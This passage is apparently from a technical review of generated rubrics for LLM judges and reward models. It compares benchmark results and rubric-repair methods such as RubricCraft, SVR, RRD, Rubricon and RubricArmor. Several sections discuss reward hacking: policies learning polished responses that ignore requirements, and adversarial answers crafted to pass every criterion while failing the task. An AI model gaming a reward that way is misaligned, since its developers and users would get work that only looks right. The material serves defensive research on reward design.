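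Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to specify the right criteria. Qi and colleagues would probably agree, since their definition of a misaligned rubric includes marking down reasonable safety practices. But the generated rubric matched what the requester evidently wanted, which was the description. The refusal reflects a developer's standard, or society's, as with the request to break into a neighbor's wifi. A high score on the generated rubric is a better sign that the requester got what they wanted than a high score on the human one, though that doesn't make the generated rubric a suitable reward for training.

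With rubrics that Gemini-3-Flash wrote using an OpenRubrics-style prompt, the judge picked the preferred response in only 25.3 percent of the safety pairs, compared with 91.3 percent with human rubrics. Chance would give 50 percent, so the generated rubrics consistently rewarded what the annotators rejected.

### What misreadings cost in accuracy

Defects in a rubric are weakly associated with wrong judgments. Qi and colleagues counted an average of 3.66 defects per rubric when the judge's choice contradicted the human preference and 3.15 when it agreed, a correlation of 0.16. RubricBench measures the rubric's effect more directly by changing only the rubric.

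Zhang and colleagues started from public datasets of response pairs with a recorded human preference. They kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of three ways:

- The request combined several requirements, stated or implied.
- The worse response looked better, because it was at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone.
- Judge models made at least two distinct errors when they reasoned about the pair.

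This left 1,147 pairs. General chat made up 36.5 percent of them, coding 23.9, science and mathematics 23.8, instruction following 8.8 and safety 7.0.

Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the human rubrics from the request without seeing either response. Their rubrics' advantage over the models' therefore came from the request's text and general knowledge. Two annotators worked on each request independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both agreed on. Most rubrics had four to six yes/no questions.

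Each judge then chose between the two responses in every pair under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, and the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
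| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. For the five judges that started above chance, writing their own rubric added only 1.6 to 4.4 points. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes from RubricBench that a generated rubric may do more harm than having no rubric. This happens in cases like the SQL request, but on average every judge in this table did at least slightly better with its own rubric than without one.

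A low score with a generated rubric could also come from a judge that misapplies it. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 random pairs to two human raters. The raters picked the preferred response 92 percent of the time with human rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83 percent with the human rubrics and 54 percent with the generated ones. This is the best evidence that the rubrics are at fault, since careful human raters also did poorly with them. But the raters never judged without a rubric, so the test doesn't show how much of their 31-point difference arose because the generated rubrics hurt their accuracy and how much because the human ones improved it.

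Choosing hard pairs probably exaggerates the gap. The filter kept some pairs because models had already reasoned badly about them, so scores without a rubric were partly bound to be low. A model that overlooks something when it judges will probably also overlook it when it writes a rubric. The filter did not select for requests that annotators tend to misread, and RubricBench can't be used to estimate the gap on a random sample. Hard pairs still matter for training, because a policy will learn to write long, polished responses that ignore a requirement if those responses score well, and the filter collected exactly this kind of response.

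The results on the safety pairs are dramatic, but there are only about 80 of these pairs, and leaving them out would shrink the gap for Gemini-3-Flash only from about 27 points to about 24. Most of the gap therefore comes from ordinary requests, where refusal isn't the issue.

Another difficulty is that the annotators who wrote the rubrics may share conventions with those who supplied the preferences, for instance that an assistant should ask for a missing interest rate before it calculates anything. The person who asked about savings may not share these conventions. The score of 82.5 percent with human rubrics shows that annotators can largely predict what other annotators prefer.

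Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the gap differently in *Support Vector Rubrics*. They argue that models write criteria for good responses in general, such as clarity and completeness, and that two close candidates will both meet these. On this view, a generated rubric can be too generic to separate the pair even if it doesn't misread the request. This must explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because in the SQL and savings cases the generated rubric clearly separated the two responses and favored the worse one. The annotators also wrote criteria that distinguished the responses, although they hadn't seen them either.

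### Comparing the criteria themselves

Zhang and colleagues also directly compared human criteria with criteria generated by five published rubric-writing methods. They used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge whether each generated criterion matched a human one. Two criteria counted as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria that matched none |
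|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The best method, CheckEval, recovered just over half of what the annotators considered essential. It was also the only one of the five methods to start from high-level criteria that people had chosen.

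RubricBench calls the last column the "hallucination rate", which is misleading because it counts every criterion missing from a short human list, including valid ones. If a generator writes 13 different criteria and the annotators wrote five, at least eight of the 13, or 62 percent, must go unmatched, even if all 13 are sensible. The necessity ratings suggest that far fewer criteria are actually invented, because Haiku gave only 17.9 percent of model-written criteria the score reserved for irrelevant or invented ones. List length doesn't explain the low recovery, however. RocketEval wrote about as many criteria as the annotators did and still missed nearly two thirds of theirs.

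The strict definition of a match lowers all these figures. A generated criterion that is a little broader than the human one doesn't count as a match, even if both would lead to the same verdict on almost every response. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* measured the effect of the definition on HealthBench, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 between generated and physician-written rubrics. The score was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically entail the other. The matching model applied RubricBench's definition fairly reliably, agreeing with human experts on 79 percent of a sample of 200 generated criteria.

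### More rubrics and more revision

In RubricBench, models that missed a requirement in one rubric rarely caught it by sampling more rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent as the number of sampled rubrics per request rose from 4 to 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57 percent. Asking the models to revise their rubrics did no better. Over two rounds, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7 to 46.4 to 45.7 percent and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0 to 58.6 to 58.2.

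Adding human criteria, by contrast, helped steadily. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 percent with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric and 85.3 percent with eight. On these pairs, at least, two human criteria helped more than any number of complete generated rubrics.

A likely reason is that a model repeats its own mistakes. Sampling cancels errors that vary between drafts, but 32 drafts won't correct an assumption they all share, such as that all SQL queries are convertible. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reviews research that fits this explanation, which found that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but quite different between models. That would make a second model a better source of new criteria than a second draft, though RubricBench didn't test this.

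Revising a rubric also requires the model to first recognize what is wrong with it. In a later experiment, Qi and colleagues planted known defects in expert-written rubrics and asked a strong model to name them. It was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The model failed to identify many defects even though it had been told what kinds to look for.

### Newer models

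The judges in RubricBench date from early 2026 or before, and models have improved a lot since. Three later studies reran parts of the comparison. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1 percent with no rubric and 60.3 percent with its own. The difference is about nine pairs, so the generated rubric had no measurable effect. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0 percent with its own rubrics and 83.1 percent with human ones, a gap of 24 points, close to the one in RubricBench. Criteria learned from human preference data nearly closed the gap, which suggests that the text of the request is enough for choosing good criteria if the right ones are available.

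In October, Tkachenko and colleagues compared six ways of generating rubrics, several of them far more elaborate than a single prompt. Their own method reached 59.8 percent after two rounds in which GPT-5.1 added criteria to fill gaps and removed misleading ones. An agent that could choose its own procedure reached 59.3 percent, and the rest fell between 52.4 and 58.7 percent. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they count only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, but leaving out the near-ties should have made the task easier.

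In the most recent repetition, from November, Deng and colleagues used 230 of the RubricBench pairs, with Qwen3.7-flash writing the rubrics and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash judging. The judge scored 47.0 percent with no rubric, 47.1 with a generated one and 75.1 with the human one, a gap of 28 points between the generated and human rubrics. Both models are fast and inexpensive, so the result is weak evidence about the best ones available.

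In the same study, Qwen3.8-flash also wrote rubrics for the same judge. Accuracy rose by almost 8 points to 54.9 percent, and the gap to the human rubrics shrank to 20 points. Its rubrics recovered 53 percent of the human criteria, up from 40, but the share of criteria that matched nothing on the human list also rose, from 59 to 71 percent. Since accuracy improved anyway, the unmatched criteria are probably not mostly harmful, and leaving out an essential criterion appears to hurt accuracy more than adding an extra one. This comparison covers only two models, and the newer one may also write clearer criteria, so it isn't conclusive.

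Showing the generator human rubrics for other requests helped the older model more than the newer one. Deng and colleagues propose retrieving criteria that express a similar requirement, even if the topic differs. Their method raised accuracy from 47.1 to 53.3 percent for Qwen3.7-flash, but only from 54.9 to 55.9 percent for Qwen3.8-flash. Perhaps the newer model had already learned most of what those rubrics contain.

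None of these repetitions used a top model of late 2026 to write the rubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* included Opus 5, but on 105 HealthBench conversations rather than RubricBench. For each generated criterion that a response failed, a model edited the response to meet that criterion alone. In 82 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the generator, the edited response met no additional criteria on the physicians' rubric. The criteria a response fails are the ones that would push a policy to change its answers. Some of those that brought no gain on the physicians' rubric may be pointless, and others may cover things a patient would value but the physicians didn't think to list. The physicians' rubric can't be used to tell which are which, because it has no criterion for either.

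## Testing and correcting a rubric before training

Developers can test a rubric by running it on examples and looking for scores that are clearly wrong. This is more promising than asking a model to reread its rubric, which barely helped on RubricBench. But to recognize a wrong score, developers need evidence from outside the rubric, such as different attempts at the task, people's recorded preferences, a stronger model's answers, or bad answers designed to get full marks.

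### Comparing different attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates the first kind of test with an invented request. A user wants a Total column added to the Q3 sheet of a small sales workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. A plausible rubric requires a column labeled Total, the correct sum in each row and no changes to other sheets.

Comparing attempts reveals two gaps in the rubric that are otherwise easy to miss. One attempt fills the column with formulas such as =SUM(B2:D2), and another enters the same sums as fixed numbers. Both get full marks, but if the user later corrects a monthly figure, the total updates only in the attempt with formulas. A third attempt uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet, and it's unclear from the rubric whether restyling counts as a change.

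The paper treats live formulas as something the requester "plainly cares about." Most people probably would care about them, but the request doesn't mention them, and someone sending final figures to a client might prefer fixed numbers. Comparing the attempts reveals a choice that the request left open, and a model then has to guess which option the requester wants.

RubricCraft looks for four kinds of defect:

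- Unfairness: attempts that do what the requester asked still fail a criterion.
- Incompleteness: attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers.
- Non-discrimination: every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion.
- Non-checkability: the judge can't base its verdict on the available evidence, so the verdict may change if the judge tries again.

If every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion, that is a warning sign, but the criterion may still belong in the rubric. For example, all the attempts might leave the other sheets in a spreadsheet unchanged, and the user would still want the rubric to check for that.

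The repair loop starts with several attempts, ideally from different models. A judge grades each attempt on each criterion and cites evidence for the grade. Another model looks for the four defects, and a "fixer" model edits the rubric by rewording unfair criteria, adding missing ones, merging or deleting useless ones, and replacing those the judge can't check. The judge then regrades the same attempts, so any change in the scores comes from the rubric. The loop stops when the rubric passes the checks or the maximum number of rounds is reached. For the main experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues used a simpler version with one new attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol in each round.

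RubricCraft tested its rubrics on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, which supplies a reference workbook for each task. Three models completed every task, and an output counted as wrong if fewer than 80 percent of its target cells matched the reference. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5 percent of the 312 wrong outputs, while rubrics that the same model wrote from a simple prompt passed 42.6 percent. RubricCraft's rubrics rejected none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, and the simple-prompt rubrics rejected 2.6 percent of them.

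However, repair doesn't explain this improvement. RubricCraft's generator had a more carefully designed prompt and, probably more importantly, saw how the reference solution differed from the original workbook. The prompt-only generator saw only the task and the original workbook. To separate these effects, Hasanbeig and colleagues graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs on 242 tasks with four sets of rubrics, three times each:

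| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft before repair | 32.7% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using attempts by three models | 40.6% |

Repair using one attempt made little difference to how well the rubrics did. Repair using three models' attempts seems to have made them worse, but some of the reference workbooks were wrong. Reviewer agents examined 19 repairs that only the three-model comparison had triggered. They judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful, and they found errors in the reference for 11 of the tasks. So some of the outputs that the repaired rubrics passed were right, even though they were counted as wrong against the reference. Other repairs did make the rubrics worse, for example by making them accept a mistake that all three models had made.

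The main weakness of this approach is that it misses mistakes all the models share. If every model pastes fixed numbers, comparing their attempts won't reveal that formulas were an option. The attempts show where a request is ambiguous, but seeing how someone resolved the ambiguity requires a reference solution, which few requests have.

RubricCraft used an average of 13.9 model calls and 575,000 tokens per task. Each rubric needs this processing only once, but at that rate the 130,000 requests in WildChecklists would take about 75 billion tokens. Ordinary chat requests would presumably need fewer tokens than spreadsheet tasks.

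### Learning from people's preferences

Preference data shows which response a person chose, information that model attempts lack. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues used such data to build Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), a bank of about 1,000 criteria that serves all requests. They started with 36,591 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that the preferred response met better than the rejected one. For each new request, a small neural network selects six criteria from the bank based on the request's wording.

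To compare responses A and B, the judge gives each selected criterion a score z. The score is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if their verdicts match, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever response is better on that criterion. SVR then multiplies each score by the criterion's relevance to the request, α, and its general importance, w, and adds the results:

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α₆w₆z₆

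A positive F means A is preferred. Suppose A is the flat Lisbon tour and B is the castle tour. Only A passes a criterion about suiting the audience, which has a combined weight of 0.6 and contributes 0.75, and only B passes a criterion about clear headings, which has a combined weight of 0.2 and contributes −0.25. If there are no other differences, F is 0.5 and the flat tour is preferred.

Training adjusts α and w so that F favors the responses people preferred. It then focuses on the pairs that SVR still misranks or ranks correctly by a margin of at most 0.2. For each of these, a model writes a plausible but worse version of the preferred response, and the method looks for new criteria that distinguish the two. It also drops criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

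Rubric-ARM, another 2026 method, also learns from preferences. It alternates between training a model to write rubrics and training a model to judge with them. Sun and colleagues compared both methods on RubricBench, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge:

| Source of the rubric | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| The judge itself | 59.0% | 48.8% |
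| SVR | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Human annotators | 83.1% | 92.5% |

SVR cut the gap between the judge's own rubrics and the human ones from 24.1 points to 0.3, although it remained 8.7 points behind the human rubrics on safety. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria in the bank concern safety, because HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which refusing was the issue. Rubric-ARM did worse than no rubric, perhaps partly because its rubric writer has only 8 billion parameters.

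The result for SVR is weaker evidence about intent than it looks, because some of RubricBench's pairs come from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86 percent of training examples that shared a 13-word sequence with any of their test sets, so SVR is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But the two datasets still have other things in common, such as the instructions that annotators followed and the kinds of response they compared, so SVR could have learned the habits of one group of annotators.

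Results on three other benchmarks give this suspicion some support. SVR averaged 87.2 percent, compared with 87.0 for the same judge without a rubric. Sun and colleagues attribute the small difference to the high starting score, which left little room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because SVR lowered accuracy on two sets of safety questions, from 91.4 to 82.8 percent and from 83.3 to 72.4. But it raised accuracy on requests with precise instructions from 67.5 to 81.9 percent, so at least some of what it learned is useful elsewhere.

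It's also unclear what SVR checks. Nearly half of the RubricBench pairs concern code, science or mathematics, but of the 45,693 criterion selections Sun and colleagues counted there, only 32 were of code criteria and 2 of science or math criteria. SVR still picked the preferred response in more than 80 percent of the code, science and math pairs. It seems to predict people's choices mostly from general features of the responses and not from whether the code runs. That may be good enough for choosing between two existing responses, but a policy in training could learn to produce those features without writing working code.

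SVR and the human rubrics reached the same accuracy but disagreed on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one of these pairs, a user had asked for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. SVR ranked four bullet points of advice above the rewritten text, because its criteria rewarded clear structure and the bank had no criterion for whether the response did the task. Another user had pasted 29 numbers without explanation, and SVR ranked a confident calculation above a question about what the user wanted.

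Preferences thus add knowledge of the differences that annotators tend to care about. This knowledge goes beyond the wording of the request, but it describes a typical person rather than this particular requester. The method needs tens of thousands of human comparisons and about 20 GPU-hours of training, after which producing rubrics takes almost no further labeling or compute. Sun and colleagues haven't used SVR as a reward. That would require it to score responses one at a time, and its accuracy on RubricBench fell to 79.7 percent when it did so.

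A method called C2 trains the judge to recognize when a rubric is unreliable. Such a judge might ignore the unrequested JSqlParser requirement, but it would then have to rely on its own interpretation of the request. This helps only if that interpretation is more accurate than the rubric generator's.

Past rubrics are another source of human judgment. RubricDuo, the retrieval method that Deng and colleagues tested on RubricBench, sorts old criteria by the requirement they express. It drafts a rubric from similar requests, then revises each criterion using old criteria about the same requirement. For the hotel request with mandatory fees, the useful precedent is a restaurant request's rubric, which checks that the total includes a service charge.

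On RubricBench, the revision step accounted for 3.2 points of RubricDuo's modest gain in accuracy. RubricDuo did better on HealthBench, where it could draw on 1,000 physician-written rubrics. There, the share of pairs in which the better response scored higher rose from 40.0 to 52.0 percent, compared with 56.1 percent for the physicians' own rubrics. The share was 47.9 percent when RubricDuo could draw only on RubricBench's general rubrics. Old rubrics seem most useful when their writers had the same standard in mind, and they can't help with a requirement that nobody has written down before.

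### Splitting, filtering and reweighting criteria

A criterion that nearly every answer meets may be too broad. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, built a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) around this idea. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the request and eight sample answers, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
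2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Suits people in their late seventies" might become criteria about staircases, distances and places to sit.
3. A filter removes any criterion that favors an answer by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one by GPT-4o.
4. Another filter removes criteria that overlap or conflict with others.
5. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, and RRD then assigns the weights.

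On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The weights matter because splitting tends to produce criteria that pass or fail together. If a Lisbon rubric has one criterion about steep hills and another about staircases, a hilly route loses credit twice for much the same fault. RRD therefore sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a vector of ones. Suppose the hill and staircase criteria have a correlation of 0.8, the rest-break criterion is unrelated to both, and all three vary equally. The hill and staircase criteria then get weights of about 0.75 each, and the rest-break criterion gets 1.

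Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong response. In the simplest case, the rubric has m equally weighted criteria. Each favors the better response by an average of μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has a correlation of ρ:

P(error) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

If the criteria are independent, each new one lowers the limit. But if ρ is 0.2, 20 criteria are equivalent to only about four independent ones, and adding more can never make them equivalent to more than five.

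The formula assumes that every criterion favors the better response on average, but a misreading can make this false. A criterion that rewards handling "all the cases" in the SQL request favors the worse response, and changing its weight to allow for correlation doesn't fix that. RRD relies on comparing the strong and weak models to catch such criteria. But if GPT-4o claimed to convert every query and Llama admitted that it couldn't, the filter would keep the bad criterion and remove one that rewarded honesty. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty or a refusal, and they recommend turning it off or replacing it in those areas.

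Splitting a criterion can also add requirements that weren't in the request. If each of the eight tours successfully fits into one day, RRD would still treat that criterion as too broad and look for narrower ones, such as a finishing time or a number of minutes at each stop. The requester may not care about either. Shen and colleagues note that aggressive splitting can produce criteria that reflect quirks of the sample answers, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit this.

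On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and only 42.9 percent with a rubric it had written from the request alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8 percent when GPT-4o also saw the sample answers while writing the rubric. Splitting and filtering raised it to 70.0 percent, and the correlation-based weights to 73.3. The sample answers produced the largest gain, but the result also depended on which model wrote them. The full method scored 62.3 percent with samples from GPT-4o only and 72.4 percent with samples from Gemini only.

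JudgeBench mostly tests correctness, and GPT-4o also wrote both responses in each of these pairs. Gemini's answers probably helped by supplying facts and reasoning that GPT-4o lacked, so they are a good source of knowledge about a subject, but not necessarily about what a requester wants. RRD also raised accuracy from 67.1 to 73.7 percent on about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. This is better evidence about intent, because people on that site compare answers to their own prompts.

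On RubricBench, however, RRD scored slightly below the judge's own rubrics. Sun and colleagues measured 57.6 percent with a version they rebuilt from the paper's description, since no code was available. Their run also took a lot of computation. For 1,147 requests, it used 9,176 sample answers, 13,981 calls to split criteria and 273,232 verdicts on the samples, or about 238 verdicts per request.

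### Checking coverage and attacking the rubric

Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues published in October 2026, combines several tests. It selects the best of five draft rubrics and then repairs it. The first repair adds useful criteria from the other four drafts. The second breaks the request into requirements and adds a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't cover.

Rubricon then tests the rubric with new answers. A model writes deliberately weak answers whose flaws the rubric might miss, and a reviewer lists the defects in each after seeing only the task and the answer. Next, the model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion, and a reviewer lists what it still needs to be a good answer. Rubricon uses both lists to add criteria. Finally, it deletes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, along with those that a weak model's answers pass noticeably more often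 than a strong model's.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely rankings under the rubric matched rankings under experts' rubrics after each step, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Step | Correlation with experts' rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Select the best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check coverage of the request | 0.362 | 24.6 |
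| Probe with weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Probe with answers meant to pass | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Delete misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Rubricon's check that every requirement in the request has a criterion made no difference on average. This fits the idea that models rarely miss explicit requirements, though the check might still catch an occasional omission, such as the hotel's mandatory fees. Rubricon doesn't check that each criterion has a basis in the request, so an unrequested requirement to use JSqlParser could pass every step, especially if the strong model happened to use that library.

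The probes with new answers helped more, and a second round of repairs raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD. But Rubricon grades eight sample answers three times on every criterion, so choosing among five drafts of about 20 criteria alone takes roughly 2,500 verdicts per request. Even so, its rubrics were still far less accurate than human ones on RubricBench.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, built around trying to exploit the rubric before a policy can. An attacker model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. The attack succeeds only if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails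 at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three without a change.

In one of the paper's examples, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a criterion for the location. The added criterion makes the rubric harder to exploit but hardly matters to someone who only wanted the name of the capital.

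Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, math, code, safety and chat. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, average accuracy rose from 70.1 percent before the attacks to 77.1 percent after. The rubrics for JudgeBench grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

Writing out the bad answer mattered. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker just described possible defects, and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defects. A concrete answer probably helps because the judges can check whether the defect exists, whereas a model that criticizes a rubric without an example answer may try to fix problems that aren't there.

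Rubrics from stronger generators need less repair on questions with a correct answer. With GLM-5.1, the attacks raised accuracy on JudgeBench only from 85.4 to 86.3 percent, but on a set of difficult chat requests they raised it from 72.6 to 78.0 percent. RubricArmor needs many model calls for each request, although it stops early for more than half of the requests.

An attack provides a new example of failure but no new information from the requester. The quality judge works from the request and any earlier conversation, so it could recognize that a Lisbon tour is useless if its main museum has closed, but it couldn't account for the father's knee surgery, which the request doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues warn that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

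The attacks also find only rubrics that are too lenient, since an attack succeeds when a bad answer gets full marks. If a rubric wrongly requires JSqlParser, the attacker can use JSqlParser and look for a weakness elsewhere. To expose the unfair criterion, testers need a good answer that fails it, such as a working converter built with a different library.

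## Judging each criterion and checking the judge against people

Judges can easily disagree about whether "take breaks as needed" gives the Lisbon couple their rest breaks, and so can people. Developers can put such questions to a judge in several ways, which differ in cost and in how well the verdicts match people's.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A judge needs 32 calls to check eight tours against four criteria one at a time, but only eight if it checks all four criteria in each call. Checking them together usually gives worse verdicts. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on criteria that people had written or checked. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses met and its accuracy on criteria they failed, so a judge that always answers yes scores 50 percent.

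| What the judge does | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The slower method also made different judges' scores more similar. When three judges scored the same responses against the whole checklist at once, without giving reasons, their scores ranged from 55 to 80 percent. When they judged each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons, their scores ranged from 62 to 74 percent.

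Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that judges lean toward yes when they answer all of a request's questions together. On InFoBench's yes/no questions, Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, was 0.464 between GPT-4o's scores and people's with a separate call for each question, and 0.167 with one call for all of them. The researchers suspect that a first impression of the response carries over from one question to the next. In GRPO, a lean toward yes also leaves fewer criteria that separate the responses.

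### Sampled scores and small programs

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each response on each checklist item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. The researchers sample 25 scores for each response and item, then average them. For "take breaks as needed", the scores might range from 20 to 80 and average 45, which preserves uncertainty that a single yes or no would hide.

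Language models are poor at counting tasks, such as checking whether a text contains the letter R three times. The model therefore also writes a short program for any item that it is highly confident a program can check exactly. The program gives the item either 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the average of the program's score and the judge's.

Averaging only partly protects against a bad program. In the Spanish translation example, where the program passed the gibberish and the judge gave it 0, the averages are 97.6 for the correct translation and 50 for the gibberish. That is enough for DPO, which only needs the correct translation to score higher, but a method that used the score itself as the reward would give the gibberish half the maximum reward.

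The evidence that programs help is mixed. On FollowBench, the trained model met every constraint in 75.3 percent of cases when scored by both the judge and programs during training, 73.8 percent with the judge alone and 73.6 percent with programs alone. Adding programs to the judge raised the result on content constraints from 55.2 to 66.4 percent, but lowered it on format constraints from 68.7 to 64.0 percent, even though programs should be best at checking format. Programs also suit few criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model look for matches between 75 criteria and four simple checkers for defects such as repetition and cut-off endings, and it found none.

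The procedure is expensive. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives the grading time on one machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Scores per item | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Training the policy afterwards took about three hours on the same machine. With fewer samples, the policy did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench became less consistent, with significant losses on content and situation constraints. These constraints are often ambiguous, so a judge's scores for them probably vary more.

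Huynh and colleagues got a graded score from a single call by reading the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". If these are 0.45 and 0.30, the score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. This takes much less compute than sampling, but it doesn't capture the variation that arises when a judge reasons before answering and its reasoning differs each time.

### How often judges and people agree

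To check a judge, researchers ask people to apply the same criteria to the same responses and count how often the verdicts match. This raw figure can flatter a judge. If a judge and a person each answer yes 80 percent of the time at random, they will still agree on 68 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Several studies report kappa for single criteria. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, checked their judge on math solutions that a policy wrote during training. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, studied plans for machine learning research. Pan and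 colleagues checked the labels that a panel of models had assigned in their benchmark.

| Comparison | Sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and two authors, math (Xie and colleagues) | 664 verdicts | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| Judge and first reviewer, exams (*BLUEX v2*) | 200 verdicts | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Judge and second reviewer, exams | 200 verdicts | 87.0% | 0.64 |
| The two exam reviewers | 200 verdicts | 94.5% | 0.82 |
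| Model panel and annotators, instructions (Pan and colleagues) | 160 verdicts | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| Model jury and experts, research plans (Goel and colleagues) | 100 research goals | not given | 0.30 |

The first two rows have almost the same raw agreement, but kappa is lower for the exams because chance alone would produce more matches there. When Xie and colleagues ran the math judge ten times on the same solutions, its verdicts agreed 98.3 percent of the time, so running it more times could have removed only a little of its disagreement with the authors.

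An agreement rate near 90 percent still leaves many wrong scores. If a judge gets 90 percent of verdicts right and its errors are independent, it judges all four Lisbon criteria correctly for only 66 percent of tours, and all ten items of a longer rubric correctly for only 35 percent of responses.

The exam judge's most common mistake was to pass an answer that people failed. *BLUEX v2* treats this as better than failing an answer that people passed when a benchmark is used to rank models, but it is probably worse in training, where undeserved credit tends to do more harm.

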